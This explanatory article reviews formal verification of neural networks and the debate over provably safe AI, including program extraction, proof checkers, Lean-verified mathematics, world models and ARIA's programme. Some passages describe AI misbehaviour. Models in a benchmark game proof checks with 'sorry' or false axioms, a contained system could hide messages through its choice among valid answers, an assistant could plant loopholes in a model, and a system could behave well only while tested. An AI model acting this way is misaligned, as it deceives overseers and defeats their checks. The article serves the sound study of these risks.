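This is the method taught in schools, and it can be proved correct in a few lines. The sum b + c + d can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and in each case it equals the written digit plus twice the new carry. So each column is right if the carry into it is right, and the first carry is 0. Michaud and colleagues proved the program correct for all binary numbers in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

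The adder therefore has the strongest kind of parity, which is parity with a written specification. MIPS doesn't prove that the program matches the network it came from, and for the other tasks Michaud and colleagues relied on tests. They counted a task as solved if the program was right on every test example, and MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, solved 30 of the 62 from examples, including 11 that MIPS did not.

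Michaud and colleagues left out any task that the networks failed to learn, so the 30 failures among the 62 tasks came from the extraction. In some, the hidden states were too noisy to give a correct table. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in a continuous quantity that didn't form clusters. The networks were also tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state.

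### Deploying the program instead of the network

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the developers of MIPS, proposes in *Provably Safe AI* to make this the general practice. Powerful networks would discover new algorithms, AI systems would write them out as formally verified code, and engineers would deploy only the code. Tegmark compares the network to a researcher who invents a way to fly a rocket. People would ask the researcher for the algorithm as code and verify it, rather than put the researcher at the controls.

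Under this plan, the code doesn't need parity with the network if it meets a complete specification. But the plan works only for abilities that fit into a program and have such a specification. A program that detected pedestrians would have no complete specification, so the main evidence for it would still be tests. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. The results from VIPER and MIPS don't test this conjecture, because they concern simple games, control problems and short calculations.

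### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to shorten proofs about a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. The 151 trained copies of the transformer averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The aim was to prove a lower limit on each copy's accuracy with much less computation than testing every input.

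The transformer has one attention step and no ReLUs. Attention gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the transformer copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights. Gross and colleagues found that the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 49, the three 49s have a combined relative weight of 3, compared with 3.4 for the 50, so the 50 still outweighs them.

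Because the output depends on a weighted mixture, a proof can cover complicated inputs by checking simpler ones. To prove that the transformer is right on (3, 60, 17, 9), it is enough to check inputs such as (3, 60, 3, 9) and (17, 60, 17, 9), which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of cases is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs also use the pattern in the attention weights.

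| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than the exhaustive proof, which runs every input, and loses less than five percentage points. It would also scale much better, since by the paper's formulas, inputs of five numbers instead of four would multiply its work by about 1.6 and the exhaustive proof's by 80.

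The proved accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out parts of the transformer. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by replacing those parts with zeros or averages and checking that the network still works. A proof must hold even if the unexplained parts behave atypically, so Gross and colleagues set them to the values that would lower accuracy the most.

This can ruin a proof even when the unexplained part hardly matters in practice. One path in the transformer carries the last number straight to the output and has almost no effect on accuracy. When the proof used only a standard matrix approximation for this path, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003 per cent. A more careful bound on what the approximation left out raised the guarantee to 63.3 per cent.

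These worst-case errors multiply when one component feeds another, much as interval bounds loosen with depth. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and their transformer has only one layer. They suggest that future work could estimate how such errors typically combine, but this would give up the worst-case guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses using the method instead to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter limit.

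### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that interpretability researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix everything outside it at constant values, often zero, and compare its outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead requires a proof that the circuit's scores stay within a tolerance of the network's for every input in a region. Such a proof establishes input-output parity between the network and a part of itself.

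Hadad and colleagues' method gives the verifier alpha,beta-CROWN a combined network that contains the original and a copy of the circuit, both receiving the same input. The method starts with the whole network as the circuit and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match. They compared this with a version that checked only sample inputs, and produced 100 circuits with each. All 100 circuits from the proof-based method stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

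| Images | Sample-based circuits that kept within the tolerance | Average time, samples | Average time, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger. For the small photographs, they contained 19.2 filters on average, compared with 16.5 for the sample-based ones.

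Fixing the rest of the network at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because those components may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove a second guarantee, which holds for any values the rest of the network could take on inputs in the region. Circuits found by using zeros or averages met this requirement in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases.

Removing components one at a time doesn't always find the smallest circuit, because two components can cancel each other. Suppose three components return the bits x2, x1 and x1, and the network returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is always x2. Removing both copies leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the search keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search can't get stuck like this if a circuit that matches the network's output still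 matches it whenever components are added, and they give conditions that guarantee this property.

Finding such a circuit makes the first proof harder, since the verifier has to handle the full network and the circuit together. Later proofs might be easier, because a limit proved for the circuit also holds for the network to within the tolerance. But the experiments used only small image networks.

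A proof can also cover one component of a much larger model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small blocks that learned, on three language models, to answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. In all 23 runs where training succeeded, a proof shows that the block answers correctly for problems of any size, provided that the statements contain no cycle, the question is about two different people, and the block runs for the prescribed number of loops. Lean, the proof-checking language behind TorchLean, confirmed nine of these proofs.

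The same checks rejected a block that had answered all 3,000 random test problems correctly. In those tests the block looped until its answer stopped changing, but when run for the prescribed number of loops, it fails on chains of four or more statements. All these proofs start from the bits a block receives. The researchers could only measure how reliably the language model turns text into those bits, so almost all of the model remains outside the proof.

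### Checking each answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a network reports that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, and adds the numbers −9 and 47 as evidence. The checker confirms that 2 divides both numbers and that

240 × (−9) + 46 × 47 = 2.

Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 2 and cannot be larger than 2. The checker needs only a few multiplications and divisions, and its result is correct whether the answer came from a well-designed algorithm or a badly trained network.

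Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a network that supplies such evidence a Self-Proving model, and use the greatest common divisor as their test case. In their general definition, the network may have to answer several rounds of questions from the checker. The checker must reject wrong answers on every input, whatever produced them, though some versions allow a small chance of error. The network needs only a high probability of giving a correct answer that the checker accepts, on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Training can achieve this average-case guarantee, while the worst-case guarantee comes from a proof about the checker, which is much smaller than the network.

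The same approach can apply to actions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark, 2023) argues that people can require even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. In the simple case of the vancomycin controller, a checker can test the safety condition for each proposed dose with one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, but the guarantee still depends on the model of the patient's body.

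### Proof assistants and verified code

A proof assistant such as Lean does this kind of checking for mathematics and software. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Only the kernel has to be right, and Tegmark says such a checker is about 300 lines of Python.

For software, the theorem is that a program meets its specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write both the program and the proof from the specification alone. One task is to add two binary numbers given as strings of bits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the two numbers. The adder that MIPS found would be a suitable program for this task.

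The models usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 82 per cent in Dafny. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Dafny and Verus use SMT solvers to fill in many proof steps automatically, and about 4,000 of the Lean tasks had no counterpart in the other languages. On the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The results date from September 2025, so current models probably do better.

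Most of these tasks involve a single function. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses a benchmark in which models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing software repository, which is closer to how engineers work.

A solution can pass the check without proving what it was supposed to prove. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so they can work on the rest first. Other languages let users assume a statement without proving it, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. Bursuc and colleagues therefore searched every solution for such shortcuts, including some they discovered only when models used them.

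They also found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation between languages, and others were incomplete from the start. Even a good specification covers only the properties written into it. The one above sets no limit on running time, so an adder that took a year to return the right sum would meet it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

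Many of the proofs OpenAI released come with a version in Lean. A mathematician can trust one of these without any guarantee about the model, even if the model failed on every other problem. But some manuscripts have no Lean version, and OpenAI warns that these could contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

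Someone who understands the problem also has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the manuscript claims. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Lean's definitions can also differ from those in textbooks, so that 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. Checking the formal statement takes less work than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter.

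This matters particularly when the same model writes the argument and translates it into Lean. OpenAI worked this way on ten earlier results in August, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for those results contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks a gap in a proof. Readers still have to check separately for a wrong statement or an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

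*OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the advisory group described the October release as the start of a process. Even where the proofs are correct, mathematicians still need time to understand the results and connect them to existing work.

### Answers that no program can check

Mathematics and some programming tasks suit this approach because people can state exactly what a right answer is. For most of what people ask of AI systems, they can't. A checker can confirm that a summary has fewer than 200 words, but not that it is fair to the original. It can confirm that a medical report has every field filled in, but not that the diagnosis is right. Nobody has specified exactly what counts as a "pedestrian" in a photograph, which is as much of a problem for a checker as for a verifier.

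Nor can a checker confirm local robustness from a single answer, since that property compares the labels of many images.

The system also needs a fallback for when the checker rejects an answer. A mathematician can discard a failed proof and try again. A vancomycin controller can give no dose, which keeps the concentration within the limit but may leave the infection untreated. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system has no neutral option, because giving no advice leaves the aircraft on its current course. If its checker rejects an advisory seconds before a possible collision, another controller has to take over, and engineers would need to show that this controller is safe.

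## Should provable safety be the goal for advanced AI?

Some researchers want to go beyond checking single doses or theorems and require proof before any powerful AI system may act. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

Advocates of provable safety start from the possibility of an adversary more capable than the people testing the system. Passing a test is evidence about inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs the testers missed, and a more capable attacker finds more of them. However, even a highly intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and a small program can check a proof too long for any person to have found. People could therefore use the work of an AI system they don't trust, as long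 as it came with a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put such checks at every stage of a dangerous plan. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, computer chips would not run programs without a safety certificate, and the DNA synthesis machines and the drones meant to spread the virus would not work without a proof of safety. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would get the checks first, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Governments would require hardware makers to build in the checks.

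Proponents of provable safety consider the inner workings of today's language models too messy to verify. They instead expect deployed systems to be mostly ordinary programs, which AI would help write in a form suited to verification. The computability argument concerns arbitrary programs, so it would not rule out verifying these.

The argument about adversaries is right that an attacker can't break a theorem, but a theorem rules out only the behaviour it covers. Even with a proof about the program, an attacker may still exploit a faulty chip, bribe an operator or do some harm that nobody thought to forbid.

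### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how a proof could cover effects in the world. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each output of the AI system.
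- A safety specification states which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or some weaker quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The vancomycin study has all three. Its world model is the formula for the drug's concentration in the blood, its specification is the safe limit on that concentration, and Marabou and Rocq together are the verifier. Without the formula, the researchers could have proved a limit on the dose but not on the concentration, which is what harms the kidneys.

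The verifier can act as a gatekeeper that examines each action the AI system proposes and allows only those it can show to be safe, so it doesn't have to analyse the system itself. This answers one objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but replies that the guarantees concern the world model, not the large AI model.

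Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The two scales are separate, so level 3 on one doesn't correspond to level 3 on the other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
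| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules built from parts that AI has written and people have audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
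| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |

By their own account, some of these approaches are too weak to count as guaranteed safe. The verifier's answer can also vary in strength, and Ammann lists three kinds:

- a yes-or-no proof, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time,
- a proven limit on a probability, for example at most a 1 per cent chance that a component gets hotter than 15 °C, and
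- an estimate of such a limit, with a proof that the estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough.

Such an estimate provides much less than most people would expect from the word "guaranteed". The computation may stop without having found a rare way for the system to fail, and the estimate will then be too low.

### What can be proved about a self-driving car?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, includes a formula for a safe following distance:

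safe gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − w² / (2c).

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The car takes time t to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most c.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with t = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then

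30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

In the worst case, the following car covers 31 metres before it responds, is then moving at 32 metres per second, and needs another 128 metres to stop. The car in front needs at least 56.25 metres to stop. The following car is never slower than the car in front, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped. If the cars start more than 102.75 metres apart, they don't collide.

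This proof covers every pattern of braking within the stated limits. It holds even if a neural network does the driving, provided that a simple program takes over and brakes whenever the gap shrinks to the safe distance. It also rests on assumptions of several kinds:

- Physics: the car can brake by at least 4 metres per second squared. On a road slippery enough to halve this, stopping takes 256 metres instead of 128.
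- Sensors: the car measures the gap and both speeds correctly. If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss one in a million. Heavy snow may blind both at once, and the one-in-a-million figure then no longer applies.
- Other drivers: the car in front slows by at most 8 metres per second squared. If it hits a stationary lorry, it will stop much faster.
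- Software and hardware: the program runs as written and really does control the brakes.

Engineers can drop some assumptions, but doing so can make the car less practical. If they allowed for the car in front stopping instantly, the safe gap would be 159 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep pulling into it. RSS also relies on assumptions about how pedestrians move, and these are harder to drop, because a car that allowed for anyone on the pavement to jump out at any moment could hardly drive through a town.

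The proof also doesn't cover a lorry hitting the car from behind. Rules like these are meant to show that the car won't cause a collision, which is weaker than showing that it won't be in one.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, objects more broadly that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the system would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. A car, for example, may meet a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when engineers wrote its world model. Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from", and measuring progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions. The new name would make it harder to mistake the theorem about braking for a promise that the car is safe.

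### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay that Ammann answers at length, argues that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers list specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't come about.

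Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, it is right whether the true value is 20 or 49. Likewise, a model can assume only that a person will act within a stated range, as the RSS formula does for the driver in front. The verifier then has to show that every action in that range leads to an acceptable outcome.

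Her example of a useful simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The robot could beat most people, which shows that a rough model can be good enough to win points. A guarantee is a much harder standard. She notes that the robot's model has no certified limit on its error, and the critics doubt anyone can supply one.

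Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This second argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the defender's model has to be right about every plan the attacker might try.

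They show that if a model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 96.5 per cent for an hour but only 42 per cent for a day. Somebody also has to find ε, presumably by comparing the model with observations, so the guarantee still depends on testing.

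Dickson expects guarantees to hold only over short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if a simple, trusted controller is available as a backup. The verifier then has to show only that the advanced system will spend the next couple of steps in states from which the backup can recover. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. A separate monitor compares the world model's predictions with sensor readings and can also trigger the switch to the backup.

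Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says, in a comment under Ammann's article, that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the monitor guards against errors in the world model, which a proof relative to that model can't rule out. But the need for a monitor does mean that the whole system's safety depends on more than the proof.

### Synthetic DNA

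The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a machine that proves each sequence harmless to humans before making it. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists can't yet account for all the genetic material in the human body.

Omohundro replied in another comment under Ammann's article that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine rejects all others. The misunderstanding was natural, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

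The narrower proposal is far more realistic because a program that compares a sequence with a list is small enough to verify. But the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and no proof would show that it had judged correctly. Researchers who wanted a new sequence would also have to wait for approval.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since its maker could have left a back door in the circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, and accepts that people would also need good reason to believe that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

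She also defends a more ambitious version, in which a computer does judge the sequences. It would compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in, without needing to simulate a whole body. If none could, the virus couldn't infect a human. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is tolerable in a rule meant to be cautious.

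Ammann admits that the full scheme is currently too hard. It would need to predict protein interactions without ever missing a dangerous pair. The test also covers only one route to harm, since a sequence might instead encode a poison or a crop disease.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs.

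Ammann concedes the point and doesn't think the approach suits chatbots. She recommends it for scientifically well-understood areas, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can list the states that a system must never enter. The aim is to use a powerful AI system while containing it, without having to make its goals safe.

A contained system could still hide a message in its answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the system can convey 10 bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so she also allows a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can convey.

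Hatfield-Dodds objects in his comment that supporters discuss whether the approach can work in closed, well-understood areas that exclude natural language, but justify the need for it by pointing to the dangers of current or near-future AI in general. He grants that the two arguments often come from different people. This is still the hardest of the objections to answer, because a proof about a power grid's control software doesn't constrain an AI system that persuades an engineer to switch the grid off.

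He also doubts that verified tools could replace general AI systems. In his talk, he says that hand-built software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also says a tool wouldn't remain just a tool for long, because a user could ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat. Omohundro replies that AI systems don't need goals of their own. He says any problem people want solved could go to a system that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs. "Any problem" is too strong, because people can't write a formal specification for most of what they ask of AI.

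### Will AI make proofs cheap in time?

Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but expects it to help less with the earlier steps of building the world model and writing the specification. He warns that if those steps need superintelligent AI, the help will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up these steps as they have sped up programming. An assistant could draft part of a model, or look for consequences of a specification that would surprise its author. Human experts would still have to review the result, because a deceptive assistant could write a loophole into the model.

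Progress since then supports both of them. Language models now write verified programs and long Lean proofs, so proofs are becoming easier to produce about as fast as Ammann hoped. There is no comparable evidence of progress on world models. A proof checker catches every invalid step automatically, so an AI system can try again until it succeeds, but somebody has to compare assumptions about patients or drivers with the world to find the wrong ones.

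### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

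The plan has changed considerably. ARIA (2025) said in a November interview that it had cancelled a phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so quickly that the programme expected many of the abilities it needed to arrive anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

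Software is a sensible place to start, because engineers can often specify what it should do and know most of the environment it runs in. The thesis cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs have taken enormous labour, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is accepting further applications until 31 October 2026 and will announce its decisions by 30 November.

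The programme has produced a set of tools that ARIA plans to develop into open infrastructure. The thesis describes demonstrations that the programme aims to deliver before it ends in late 2027, and relies on older work such as HACMS as evidence that they are possible. In his comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old. That defence is weaker now, as the new projects are still testing whether AI can help prove production software secure.

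Even if the programme fully succeeded, it would be unclear how much it had done for AI safety. One view in the comments is that better software security isn't an AI safety plan in itself. Another, compatible with the first, is that it would help stop governments and criminals from stealing powerful models.

### Evaluations and safety cases

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, pay people to try to provoke bad behaviour, and publish frameworks that match precautions to abilities. They don't offer proofs that the systems are safe. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an international report on AI safety, counts 12 companies that published such frameworks in 2025. It adds that companies apply the frameworks unevenly, that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify, and that safeguards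 against misuse still fail against sophisticated attacks.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is inadequate. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence supports them directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks that stand in for each, and argues that the risk is acceptable because the model fails those tasks.

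Unlike a proof, such an argument can cover matters that nobody can formalise. But no program can check it, so reviewers must judge whether the list of attacks is complete and whether the tests were hard enough. The argument also no longer holds once the model passes the tests. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, which is much harder to show against a determined attacker.

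Proofs can form part of a safety case, however. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case with quantitative guarantees, and allow it to combine theory with experiment. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the use of explicit models, but engineers achieved most of that improvement with calculations, safety margins and inspections, not machine-checked proofs. In a safety case for the self-driving car, the theorem about following distance could settle one claim, but measurements of the brakes and sensors, and records of how other people drive, would have to support the rest.
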